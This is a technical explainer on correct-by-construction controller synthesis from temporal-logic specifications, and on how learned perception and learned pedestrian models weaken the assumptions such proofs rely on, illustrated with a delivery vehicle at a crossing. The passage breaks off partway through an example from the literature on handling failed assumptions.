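# Formal safety guarantees for controllers that rely on learned perception and learned models of people

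## Controllers built from logical specifications, and the learned parts they depend on

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how hard to brake, which way to steer or whether to wait. Engineers usually write controllers by hand and then test them. In controller synthesis, an engineer instead gives an algorithm a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, along with a specification that states precisely what the machine must always, eventually or never do. The algorithm then constructs a controller and a proof that every behaviour possible in the model meets the specification. Such a controller is usually called "correct by construction".

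The method comes from computer science, where researchers first applied it to digital circuits and programs, and roboticists later adapted it to robots and vehicles. Unlike a circuit, which gets its inputs on wires, a vehicle needs a component that turns camera images into facts such as "somebody is on the crossing". That component is now usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Models of what people near the vehicle will do next are also increasingly learned from data. The proof assumes that the facts and the model are correct. If either is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it does not apply to the vehicle's actual situation.

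A small delivery vehicle nearing a pedestrian crossing must never enter the crossing while somebody is on it, and it must eventually reach its goal on the far side. No controller can meet both requirements without some cooperation from the pedestrians.

### The requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such requirements. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step. Three are enough for the delivery vehicle: p for "a person is on the crossing", c for "the vehicle is on the crossing" and t for "the vehicle is at its target". Temporal operators specify when a formula φ holds. X φ (next) means that φ holds at the next step, F φ (eventually) that it holds now or at some later step, and G φ (always) that it holds now and at every later step. φ U ψ (until) means that ψ holds now or at some later step,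 and that φ holds at every step before that one. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

The specification in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), which has a vehicle at just such a crossing, fits on one line:

G(p → ¬c) ∧ F t

The formula requires that the vehicle and a person are never on the crossing at the same step, and that the vehicle is at its target at some step. This is slightly stricter than the English rule, which only covers entering the crossing. A vehicle that enters an empty crossing and is still there when somebody steps onto it violates the formula but not the English rule.

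The first half is a safety property, which means that any run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The second half is a liveness property, which no finite stretch of driving can violate, because the vehicle might still arrive later. For example, a vehicle that has waited at the kerb for an hour has not yet violated either half.

LTL has no metres or seconds in it. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is some real-valued function of the state x, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. If d(x) is the distance in metres from the vehicle to the nearest person, the formula

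G[0,10] (d(x) − 2 ≥ 0)

reads: at every moment of the next ten seconds, the vehicle is at least two metres from the nearest person. An STL formula also has a robustness margin, a number that measures how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a survey of the field, define the margin operator by operator. For a basic statement it is the value of μ(x) itself. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" the maximum. The margin of the formula above is therefore the smallest value of d(x) − 2 over the ten seconds. If the vehicle's closest approach to a person is 2.6 metres the margin is +0.6, and if it is 1.5 metres the margin is −0.5. Because this margin is in metres, an engineer can set it directly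 beside an error, also in metres, in the vehicle's estimate of where the person is.

STL's extra expressiveness makes synthesis harder. Synthesis from LTL on finite models is generally decidable, but Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis for STL are generally undecidable. Much practical work with STL therefore searches for a trajectory that satisfies the specification by a large margin over a limited period.

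### Synthesis as a game

If the vehicle were the only thing that moved, synthesis would be a kind of route planning. An algorithm translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of steps and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. It then combines the automaton with a map of the vehicle's possible states and searches the result for a path that leads into an accepting loop. This path gives a fixed list of actions, the last part of which repeats forever.

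A fixed list cannot react to a pedestrian, so synthesis treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which is everything outside the controller. At each step the environment picks the inputs (here, whether somebody is on the crossing) and the controller responds with an output (here, wait or drive). A strategy gives the controller's response in every situation, using a finite memory of earlier steps if necessary. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, call a strategy winning if every run that can arise under it satisfies the formula, and call the formula realizable if a winning strategy exists. The controller must therefore cope with the worst the environment could do, although the definition does not assume that the environment is hostile.

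Against an unrestricted environment the delivery vehicle loses. Suppose that it needs three steps to clear the crossing and cannot reverse. A person who stands on the crossing for ever keeps the vehicle from its goal. A person can also stay on the pavement until the vehicle has driven onto the crossing and then step out, which makes p and c true together. Such a plan, which forces a violation whatever the controller does, is a counterstrategy. To rule it out the engineer has to add environment assumptions, and here two are enough:

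- G(c → X ¬p): whenever the vehicle is on the crossing, nobody is on it at the next step.
- GF ¬p: the crossing is empty again and again, without end.

Under these two assumptions, an obvious winning strategy is for the vehicle to wait while anyone is on the crossing, enter at the first step when the crossing is empty, and keep moving. Both assumptions are included because the proof requires them, not because they are established facts about pedestrians. Algorithms can search for missing assumptions, but an engineer still has to judge whether they are true.

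Solving the game for full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, attribute this to two translations. The first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula and is in general nondeterministic. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts if some sequence of choices among them succeeds. In a game, those choices would have to be right before the environment had made its later moves. The second translation therefore makes the automaton deterministic, which can enlarge it exponentially again. Deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm avoids the double exponential in the worst case. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes that the time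 is only polynomial in the number of states of the model. Bloem and colleagues recall that these worst-case results gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners.

Their own remedy is a restricted form of specification, generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ)

Each a and b is a condition on the current state, with no temporal operators. If every a holds infinitely often, then every b must hold infinitely often. The game also has initial conditions and step-by-step rules for each player. The algorithm solves such a game in a number of steps proportional to mnN², where N is the number of states and each step handles whole sets of states at once. This is polynomial in the size of the game, but the game can be large, since twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states.

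The resulting strategy pursues the goals b₁ to bₙ in turn. For each goal, it succeeds if the controller reaches the goal and moves on to the next, or if the play stays forever in states where some condition a is false. In the second case, an assumption has failed, so the implication is true anyway.

GR(1) can express only part of what LTL can. A GR(1) specification is a single implication with all the assumptions on one side, so it generally cannot tie several goals each to its own recurring condition (several different pairs of the form "if this recurs, that must recur"). The engineer also has to supply the more complicated properties as deterministic automata, which the general method constructs automatically but with a great deal of computation. The delivery vehicle's specification fits in GR(1) without loss. Its safety half is a rule about the controller's moves, the first assumption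 is a rule about the environment's moves, and F t becomes GF t if the model makes the vehicle stay at its goal once it has arrived.

Bloem and colleagues give a small example of a lift that relies on an assumption about people, namely that once somebody has called the lift to a floor, the request stands until the lift arrives. This assumption is harmless because the designer can make the button hold the request, but a designer cannot make pedestrians behave as a controller assumes they will.

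Their construction requires the controller to follow its own step-by-step rules as long as the environment has followed all of its rules so far. An assumption that fails later therefore doesn't permit a collision now. Once the environment makes a forbidden move, the construction allows the controller any output, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will brake.

### Probabilities in place of an adversary

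A probabilistic model allows for people stepping out sometimes, unlike an all-or-nothing assumption such as "nobody steps out". The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. The typical guarantee is that the probability of reaching a bad state within T steps is at most ε, where T is called the horizon.

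For a finite MDP, a short recursion gives the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within T steps that any controller can achieve. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. Let Vₖ₊₁(s) be 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the minimum, over the available actions a, of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′). Then V_T(s) is the lowest achievable probability starting from s. Minimising this probability alone would keep the delivery vehicle at the kerb forever, because the risk there is zero, so the engineer also has to require the vehicle to arrive.

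Suppose the vehicle spends two time steps on the crossing after entering it, and at each one somebody walks out with probability 0.01, independently of the other. The probability that the vehicle shares the crossing with a person is then 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Over a hundred independent deliveries with one such crossing each, the probability of at least one violation is about 0.87. A bound on risk is therefore of little use without the horizon it covers, such as one delivery or a hundred.

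*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) compares two kinds of guarantee. In a non-deterministic model, which lists what can happen but attaches no probabilities, every run of the controlled system must satisfy the formula. In a stochastic model, the formula must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. This second guarantee is weaker but often more realistic. It depends on the model's probabilities, and errors in them undermine it just as a false assumption undermines the first kind. The crossing experiment in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* shows how much a vehicle's behavior can depend on one setting. The pedestrian is modeled as a Markov chain, which has fixed transition probabilities and no actions, and hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 8. The designers kept the logical formula the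 same while raising the permitted risk from 0.1 to 1, 5 and then 10. The simulated vehicle stopped closer to the crossing with each increase up to 5. At 10, a limit higher than the collision penalty, it drove on and struck the pedestrian.

### The loop, and where learning enters it

So far the controller has known whether somebody is on the crossing. A real one has to find out. One step of a vehicle that steers by camera has four parts:

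- the observation, o = g(s, e): the camera turns the true state s, under conditions e such as light and weather, into an image;
- the state estimate, ŝ = h(o): the perception network turns the image into a report of the state;
- the action, u = π(ŝ): the controller π picks an action from the estimate;
- the next state, s′ = f(s, u): the vehicle moves, and the loop starts again.

Synthesis produces π and relies on f. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) likewise treats π and f as known, and treats sensing and perception as a black box that operates under an unknown probability distribution of environments.

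The difficulty with g is that nobody has an equation for what a camera will record on a wet evening. Verification tools can compute, step by step, how a set of possible states changes under a neural controller and the physics, as long as the controller's input is a short list of numbers such as position and speed. One way to analyze a system with a camera is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images from states. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this for a braking system in the driving simulator CARLA and for three standard control exercises. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also gives the image generator random inputs, to represent variation in what the camera might record, and bounds the images it can produce across all those inputs. Both papers'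 results hold for the generated images, and apply to the real camera only as far as the generator matches it.

Learning first enters through h. The proposition p in the specification refers to the real crossing, but the controller receives only the network's output, p̂. Even if the vehicle knows its own position perfectly, synthesis proves G(p̂ → ¬c), which is a fact about the network's output. The property that matters to pedestrians, G(p → ¬c), follows if p̂ is true whenever p is, meaning the network never misses a person. A single miss as the vehicle sets off can violate this property.

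False alarms can instead keep the vehicle from ever reaching its goal, for example if a poster on a wall makes the network output "person" at every step. If a false alarm occurs while the vehicle is already on the crossing, the network's output indicates that somebody has stepped out, which the assumptions ruled out. The controller's proof then does not cover the situation, even though the crossing is empty.

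In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) compute the probability that a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula, given how often its classifier makes errors. They start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to each true class, and use it to build a Markov chain of perception and controller together. In their example of a car and a pedestrian on the pavement, the probability changes with the classifier's precision and recall. However, the matrix is an average over test data, and average performance is a poor guide to unfamiliar conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalisation to situations unlike the training data among the well-known weaknesses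 of the deep networks that run learned robots, along with vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs.

Learning also enters through f. For the vehicle's own motion, f is well-understood physics. But the state s includes the pedestrian, whose next position is not a function of the steering and the brakes. For that part of the state, f needs a human model, which can be a list of moves the person may make, a set of probabilities, or a network that predicts a path from the last few seconds of movement.

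If perception is perfect, so that ŝ = s at every step, and pedestrians keep to the two assumptions, the delivery vehicle never shares the crossing with a person and eventually arrives. This guarantee holds on every run, with no probability attached and no limit on the horizon. The theorem no longer applies if the network errs, or if a child runs out after a ball while the vehicle is on the crossing. This doesn't mean that a collision will happen or is even likely, but there is no longer a proof of safety or arrival, and no number that measures how far the vehicle is from having one.

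### The challenge of verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) describes verification as checking whether a model S of a system satisfies a property Φ in a model E of its environment. For device drivers and the memory systems of computer chips, engineers can write down all three. The interface between system and environment is well defined, and where engineers are uncertain about E, they can let it include more behaviours than can really occur.

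Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone how they might change. A model that lets road users make any conceivable move doesn't solve the problem, because it produces so many spurious counterexamples that the tool's answers become useless. In the smaller delivery vehicle example, no controller passes if the pedestrian can do anything.

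The paper treats models of people separately. Earlier researchers modelled people as non-deterministic or random processes, but such models struggle with the variability of human behaviour. A model learned from data depends on the features its designer chose and on the amount and quality of the data. Seshia and colleagues ask for guarantees on how accurately human models predict, and for models that carry the uncertainty in their learned parameters into the proof, as an MDP does when it has ranges in place of exact probabilities. They are less demanding about perception. Nobody can write a formal specification of "recognises a human", but they argue that nobody needs to, because one can specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. Although this specification doesn't mention the perception network, proving it still requires some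 fact about how wrong the network can be.

Seshia and colleagues conclude that it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to make AI-based systems correct by construction in many scenarios, and they give driving as an example. One reason is that verification is undecidable in most instances. This seems the lesser obstacle, because engineers can use finite models or restricted logics such as GR(1). The other reason is that the environment is hard to model, and a faster algorithm would not make a model of human behaviour more accurate. They therefore recommend using assumptions that the vehicle can check while it is driving, and a simpler, verified backup controller for when the main one cannot be trusted.

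Nine years after the revised text, Tumova and colleagues describe a field with many more methods but largely the same problems. They write that strong guarantees often require conservative formulations, strong assumptions or heavy computation, and that uncertainty and inaccurate models still limit what engineers can use on real robots. For noisy perception, they point to probabilistic specifications and planning over distributions of possible states. Learning-based methods can handle rich data and incomplete models, but they often lack provable correctness and are often unreliable when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers model people as a source of disturbance, an adversary, a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour, while some leave people out of the model and use their feedback instead. Each of these choices supports a different guarantee, and the survey does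 not rank them.

One of its case studies is an underwater vehicle in a current. Overestimating the disturbance may leave the engineer with no feasible plan, while underestimating it may be catastrophic. Tumova and colleagues instead compute the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still meet its specification, so that an operator can compare that figure with the day's conditions before launching. For the delivery vehicle, the corresponding question is how freely pedestrians may behave before no controller can keep the vehicle both safe and moving.

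## What the proof assumes about the environment

An environment assumption states what the proof assumes about the environment, in the same logic as the specification. It is a set ψ of infinite sequences of inputs and outputs, usually given by a formula. It is sufficient for a specification φ if some controller realizes ψ → φ, which means that every run under that controller either satisfies φ or falls outside ψ. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) describes the same idea in terms of strategies. An assumption determines which environment strategies the controller must handle, and there must be at least one. Otherwise, every controller would achieve every goal, because there would be no run in which it failed.

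An assumption and a specification differ in who has to make the formula true. "The vehicle's light is red whenever pedestrians have green" is a specification for the designer of the traffic lights and an assumption for the designer of the vehicle. A prediction, by contrast, is judged by how often it is right. A pedestrian predictor that is right 99 times in 100 may be a very good one, but "the predictor is right at every step" is then a false assumption. "No pedestrian moves faster than 15 m/s" is almost useless for predicting where anyone will go, but it is true of everyone, so a proof can rest on it.

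### Three kinds of uncertainty

The difficulty of finding a true assumption depends on what the designer doesn't know. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes three cases. In the mildest, the designer knows the variables and the equations that govern them but not some of the constants. For the delivery vehicle, the designer might know that pedestrians walk in straight lines at a steady speed, but not what that speed is. In the second case, the designer knows the variables but not how they change. The vehicle has each pedestrian's position, but no rule for when one of them will step into the road. In the third, the designer doesn't know which agents and quantities matter. The model may include pedestrians but leave out dogs, cyclists and objects that have fallen off a lorry.

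Learning helps most with unknown constants. Engineers can estimate them, or ranges for them, by machine learning or by system identification, which fits a known equation to measurements. Seshia considers the other two cases much harder. A network trained on recorded paths can approximate dynamics that nobody can write down, but it only predicts how people like those in the data tend to move, while the proof requires a limit on what the next person may do.

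Learning is sometimes possible even in the third case. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) describes an agent that predicts the results of experiments on objects and infers that hidden quantities exist, which a physicist might identify as mass, size or charge. But that agent learns from experiments whose results depend on the hidden quantities, and a vehicle that meets its first escaped horse has no such record to learn from.

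### Assumptions that make a specification realizable

Designers usually find out that an assumption is missing when synthesis fails. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example simplified from a hardware design. A system must eventually grant every request, but it must not issue a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. No controller can do this, because the environment can send cancel at every step. Assuming G ¬cancel, that cancel never comes, makes the specification realizable, but the resulting controller would ignore the signal. The weaker assumption G(req → X F ¬cancel), that after each request there is eventually a step without a cancel, is also enough, and under it the controller must still take cancel into account.

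Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss a similar case, an arbiter that shares a data bus between two devices. The usual specification includes the assumption G a, that nobody ever locks the bus, solely to make the specification realizable. The weaker assumption GF a, that the bus is always unlocked again at some later point, would also make it realizable, and the arbiter would keep all its guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions to get a controller out of the algorithm rather than to describe the world it will run in. At the crossing, the equivalent of G a would be the assumption that nobody ever crosses the road.

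An assumption can also make a specification realizable only because the controller can make the assumption false. Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle adds the assumption ψ that the vehicle eventually enters the crossing. If the vehicle never leaves the kerb, ψ is false and the implication ψ → φ is true, so the synthesis algorithm may return a controller that keeps the vehicle at the kerb. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does.

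*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool chain for robot supervisors that automatically tests for a closely related defect. They also flew it on a quadcopter. The test keeps the assumptions, replaces the controller's goal with an impossible one, and solves the game again. The controller can then win only by forcing an assumption to fail. Passing this test does not show that a controller will do its job, so the tool chain also inspects each finished controller. In their experiments, some realizable specifications produced controllers that entered a loop from which they could never reach the intended goal.

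### Reading an assumption off a counterstrategy

When synthesis fails on a GR(1) specification, the same game yields a counterstrategy, which shows the environment moves that the assumption has to forbid. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) uses counterstrategies in an algorithm for a car that mostly drives itself but can hand over to its driver. The driver needs warning, so the algorithm looks for an assumption whose violation comes at least T steps before any failure.

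The first step is to choose a form of assumption that a monitor can check. Li and colleagues use conjunctions of formulas G(a → ¬X b), where a describes the current inputs and outputs and b describes the next inputs. Each formula means that whenever a holds, the environment does not do b next. The monitor needs to store only one step to check this.

The algorithm then represents the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a state of the game together with the environment's memory, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by a legal reply from the controller. The controller can fail in two ways. It can reach a dead end, where it has no legal reply and is about to break a safety rule, or the environment can keep it in a cycle forever so that it never reaches a goal. The algorithm removes the cycles by contracting every set of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node,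 and it marks the contracted cycles and the dead ends as failures.

Next it deletes every node from which a failure is fewer than T steps away. In what remains, it looks for the cheapest cut, the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the starting nodes from the danger. An edge that leads straight into a failure has weight 1. Any other edge has weight

penalty × (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the environment),

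where the engineer sets the penalty so that the weight stays below 1. The division reflects an assumption that the environment picks its moves at random, so that with many moves available a harmful one is less likely. The multiplication is there because an early handover leaves the driver in charge for longer. Finding the cheapest cut is a standard problem with fast algorithms.

Each edge in the cut represents one move b in one situation a and gives the formula G(a → ¬X b). The algorithm adds these formulas to the assumptions, then synthesizes a controller and a monitor that alerts the driver when any of them fails. Li and colleagues prove that the alert comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, and that the controller stays correct until the alert and for T − 1 steps after it. The proof requires that the counterstrategy force a failure as quickly as possible and that no run start within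 T steps of a failure. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so with half-second steps, T would have to be 5 to cover the slowest case.

Restricting assumptions to a simple form can make them contradict one another, as the paper's small example shows. The controller must keep its output y false whenever the input x is false, and must make y true infinitely often. The only assumption is that x is false infinitely often, so the environment can win by keeping x false forever. The natural repair is to assume that x is also true infinitely often (GF x), but the template cannot express this. The algorithm instead returns three formulas that together require x to be true after every legal step, which contradicts the original assumption. The new specification is therefore realizable only because no legal run satisfies all its assumptions, a flaw that the test with the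 impossible goal would detect.

In the paper's main example, one car follows another. The road has ten numbered squares in two lanes, with even numbers in one lane and odd numbers in the other. Car A, the automated one, can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view, and it must keep car B in sight. A third car, C, may get in the way. At each step, A and C can advance by up to two squares and B by one. No controller can guarantee that A keeps B in sight. If C is on square 5, B on square 8 and A on square 4 or 6, C can block A's view at the next step.

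With T = 1, the algorithm finds that one situation needs watching, with A on 4, B on 6 in front of it, and C on 1, behind it in the other lane. From there the assumption rules out three next moves:

- B advances to 8 and C to 5.
- B stays on 6 and C advances to 3.
- B stays on 6 and C advances to 5.

If any of these happens, the monitor alerts the driver at least one step before A could lose sight of B. A may not lose sight of B after such a move, because C may not intend to cut in. A monitor can easily check the three conditions because they concern only the positions of cars. But they list configurations rather than state a rule such as "C does not cut in", so a driver would learn little from them about why the car had handed over control.

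The algorithm uses no data on how drivers behave. Its result specifies what car C must not do for the proof to hold, but someone still has to find out how often real drivers do it. The algorithm also has to build the counterstrategy graph node by node because every edge needs a weight, whereas ordinary GR(1) synthesis handles whole sets of states at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Seshia adds that the method suits only problems where dividing the world into squares makes sense.

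### Starting from the vehicle

Seshia and colleagues had proposed a more general version of this idea, introspective environment modelling. An algorithm examines the system and its sensors and derives the conditions under which the system works, rather than the designer starting from a description of the world. These conditions must be sufficient for the system to meet its specification and efficient to monitor during operation, and ideally they are as weak as possible. If a person supervises the system, the conditions should also be translatable into an explanation that person can understand. Seshia later specified that the resources needed to check the assumption must grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not grow at all. The 2019 paper also requires the assumption to break well before the specification does, to give early warning of a failure.

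Seshia works through an example by hand. An autonomous car drives at 20 m/s (45 mph) in an empty lane, past a slow line of five cars, A to E, in the lane on its right. Any of them may pull out. The autonomous car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, has a range of 300 m and is assumed to give every position and speed exactly. The braking distance is 40 m, which according to the paper gives the car 2 seconds to stop. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars at most 2 m wide, so two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have 1 m between them. From this, Seshia derives the assumption that car A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and car B at less than 0.5 m/s. The assumption does not restrict cars C, D and E, which are beyond the braking distance. The autonomous car rechecks the assumption every few milliseconds.

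The example's stopping time of 2 seconds does not fit its braking distance of 40 m. A car that slows evenly from 20 m/s to a standstill averages 10 m/s, so it takes 4 seconds to cover 40 m. It would cover that distance in 2 seconds only without braking. A limit on sideways speed is the gap divided by the time available, so by the paper's reasoning, doubling the time halves the limits to 0.5 m/s for car A and 0.25 m/s for car B. This is correct for car B, which has a gap of 1 m and so an original limit of 0.5 m/s. The right figure for car A depends on how far ahead it is, which the example does not give. If it is 20 m ahead, which would explain the original limit of 1 m/s, the braking car reaches it in about 1.2 seconds, and A's limit falls only to about 0.85 m/s.

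The difference can cause a collision. Suppose B is 38 m ahead and drifts left at 0.4 m/s, and the autonomous car brakes at once. B crosses the gap after 2.5 seconds. If B's slow forward motion is ignored, the autonomous car reaches it after about 3.1 seconds, still moving at more than 4 m/s. B stays within the published limit throughout, so the monitor raises no alarm. The method still works once the number is corrected, but the example shows how easily a wrong number can enter an assumption derived by hand. Seshia calls the manual derivation tedious even for a scene this small, and wants algorithms to do it.

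### Weakest and permissive assumptions

One assumption is weaker than another if it allows more runs. A designer would like the weakest sufficient assumption, because it is the least likely to fail, but such an assumption often does not exist.

Suppose the delivery vehicle comes to a fork where each branch has a crossing that is out of sight until the vehicle has turned, and it cannot turn back. Assuming that the left crossing eventually clears is enough to guarantee that the vehicle can get through, because it can go left, and the same is true of the right crossing. The weaker assumption that at least one of them clears is not enough, because the vehicle has to choose before it knows which. Chatterjee and colleagues use a formula with the same structure to prove that a unique weakest assumption need not exist.

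A weaker assumption can also be worse for the controller, as another of their examples shows. A system must respond one step after each signal, and must never respond twice in a row. This is impossible if two signals come in succession, so the natural assumption is that they don't. One can weaken this to "no two signals come in succession, or the system at some point responds without a signal". The controller must then also succeed in runs where two signals come in succession and it responds without a signal at some point. Because it can't succeed in those runs, it must never respond without a signal, although the original specification did not forbid this.

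Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, shows that the ambiguity arises because the weakest assumption depends on the controller. Each fixed controller has a unique weakest assumption, consisting of all the runs that satisfy the specification and all the runs that the controller never produces. The weakest assumptions for different controllers may not be comparable. In one of Brenguier's examples, the controller can wait for any number of steps before it commits itself, and each number gives another optimal assumption, so there are infinitely many. The designer can narrow the choice by supplying scenarios, which are runs that the finished system must allow.

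Counting forbidden moves doesn't always single out one assumption either. Chatterjee and colleagues had stated that there is a unique smallest set of environment moves to forbid, provided that the set doesn't restrict the controller. Brenguier gives a counterexample, another fork, where it is enough to forbid the harmful move on just one branch, whichever it is, and the two possible sets are the same size. For assumptions of the form "if the environment can make this move infinitely often, it does", finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

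In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) require three properties of an assumption instead of searching for a smallest set. The assumption must be sufficient, in the strong sense that it lets the controller win from every state in which the two players could succeed by cooperating. This solves the problem of the fork, because the assumption now has to cover both branches. The assumption must also be implementable, meaning that the environment can satisfy it whatever the controller does. Finally, it must be permissive, meaning that it excludes no run that satisfies the specification.

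The delivery vehicle's two assumptions are sufficient and implementable but not permissive. G(c → X ¬p) excludes a harmless run in which somebody steps onto the crossing just as the vehicle leaves it. GF ¬p excludes a run in which the vehicle has already arrived when a crowd occupies the crossing forever. A permissive version of the first assumption would forbid people to step out only when the vehicle will still be on the crossing at the next step.

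Anand and colleagues prove that such assumptions always exist and can be built from a few simple patterns. An assumption can forbid the environment from making some moves and allow others only finitely often. It can also require the environment to keep choosing at least one move from a group if it keeps getting the chance, in some cases only if the play keeps returning to certain states. Their algorithm takes at most on the order of n⁴ steps for a game with n states. It is fast because it solves a cooperative game, in which both players want the controller to succeed. On 230 benchmark games, it took 64.8 seconds on average. A reimplementation of an older tool, which builds its assumptions from single moves as Chatterjee and colleagues do, averaged 1,079 seconds, with each of its 59 timeouts counted as a full hour.

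Permissiveness conflicts with early warning, however. A permissive assumption holds on every run that meets the specification, so any run that breaks the assumption also breaks the specification. By the time a monitor detects the failure, the specification can no longer be met, although a driver or a backup controller may still limit the harm. The cut that Li and colleagues make T steps earlier gives the driver time to act because it also forbids moves after which the run might still have met the specification. A condition such as "only finitely often" is a liveness property, so a monitor can never detect its failure. A designer who needs an alarm therefore has to accept a stronger assumption and some false alarms.

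### Something the model has no variable for

All these assumptions are formulas over variables already in the model. The delivery vehicle's model has only p, c and t, for the person, the vehicle and the target. If a dog runs out, no combination of their values describes it, so no assumption over them can exclude the dog and no monitor of such an assumption can detect it. The vehicle can run the dog over while G(p → ¬c) and both environment assumptions remain true. An engineer who thinks of dogs can add a variable for them, but this doesn't help with things that nobody has thought of.

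Seshia writes the assumption over sensor readings, which the designer does know. The true specification, Φ*, concerns the states of the system and of the environment. Since the environment's variables are unknown, the designer replaces Φ* with a specification Φ over the system's state, its sensor readings and its outputs. The assumption Ψ uses the same quantities. The two specifications are connected by a sensor model Σ, the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. The replacement is sound if, in every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*. The designer has to establish this condition, although the paper labels it a proposition.

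In the lidar example, Φ* is the condition that the distance to every object always stays above zero. Φ covers only the objects the lidar detects, and only the next few seconds. The dog needs no variable of its own under Φ, because it reflects laser pulses much as a person does. A limit on sideways speed can apply to anything that moves. The designer still has to assume something about how fast an unknown object can move, but this is now an assumption about readings, which the vehicle can check.

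The replacement fails for objects that produce no reading. A child behind a parked van is invisible to the lidar, so the vehicle can satisfy Φ until the child runs out, when it may be too late to stop. Seshia avoids this by assuming that the lidar's estimates are perfect and that its range covers the whole scene. Without these assumptions, the designer would have to argue from the physics of the sensor alone about every possible environment, including those with things nobody has listed. Seshia expects this to be easier than modelling the environments, because there are far fewer types of sensor than of environment. He leaves realistic sensor models, with noise and errors, to future work.

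This is a reasonable hope for a device that measures the distance to the nearest surface, but much less so for a camera whose network reports only the kinds of object in its training data. If the network has no label for a dog, the controller may receive the same input from a road with a dog on it as from an empty road, and an assumption stated in terms of that input would then hold in both cases or in neither.

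## What happens when an assumption fails

Synthesis proves only that the guarantees φ hold if the assumptions ψ hold (ψ → φ). If the environment violates an assumption, this implication is vacuously true (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022, *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*), so the system may behave arbitrarily.

When an assumption fails, the specification no longer restricts what the controller does. A programmer who writes a controller by hand usually produces one that carries on after a glitch, because special behaviour for the glitch would be extra work. A synthesis algorithm has no such default, and it may use the freedom to build a smaller circuit. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, give the example of an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. It must answer each request with a grant at the next step and never grant to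 both clients at once, assuming that the clients never make requests at the same step. One controller that meets this specification permanently stops granting requests after both clients make a request at the same step once.

### Four goals

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, list four things that a good controller should do:

- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions.
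- Don't be lazy: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions have failed.
- Never give up: where no strategy can force the guarantees, try anyway, since the environment may not do its worst.
- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions.

Ordinary synthesis rules out only the case in which the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. It treats the other three cases as equally good, whether both hold, both fail, or the guarantees hold despite a failed assumption. A flight controller built for at most 100 simultaneous arrivals could therefore stop serving all planes when the 101st appears, even though it could have made just one plane wait.

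The goal of cooperation rules out controllers that force an assumption to fail, as the delivery vehicle did by staying at the kerb. In an example from the same paper, r means that the environment makes a request and g that the system grants one:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

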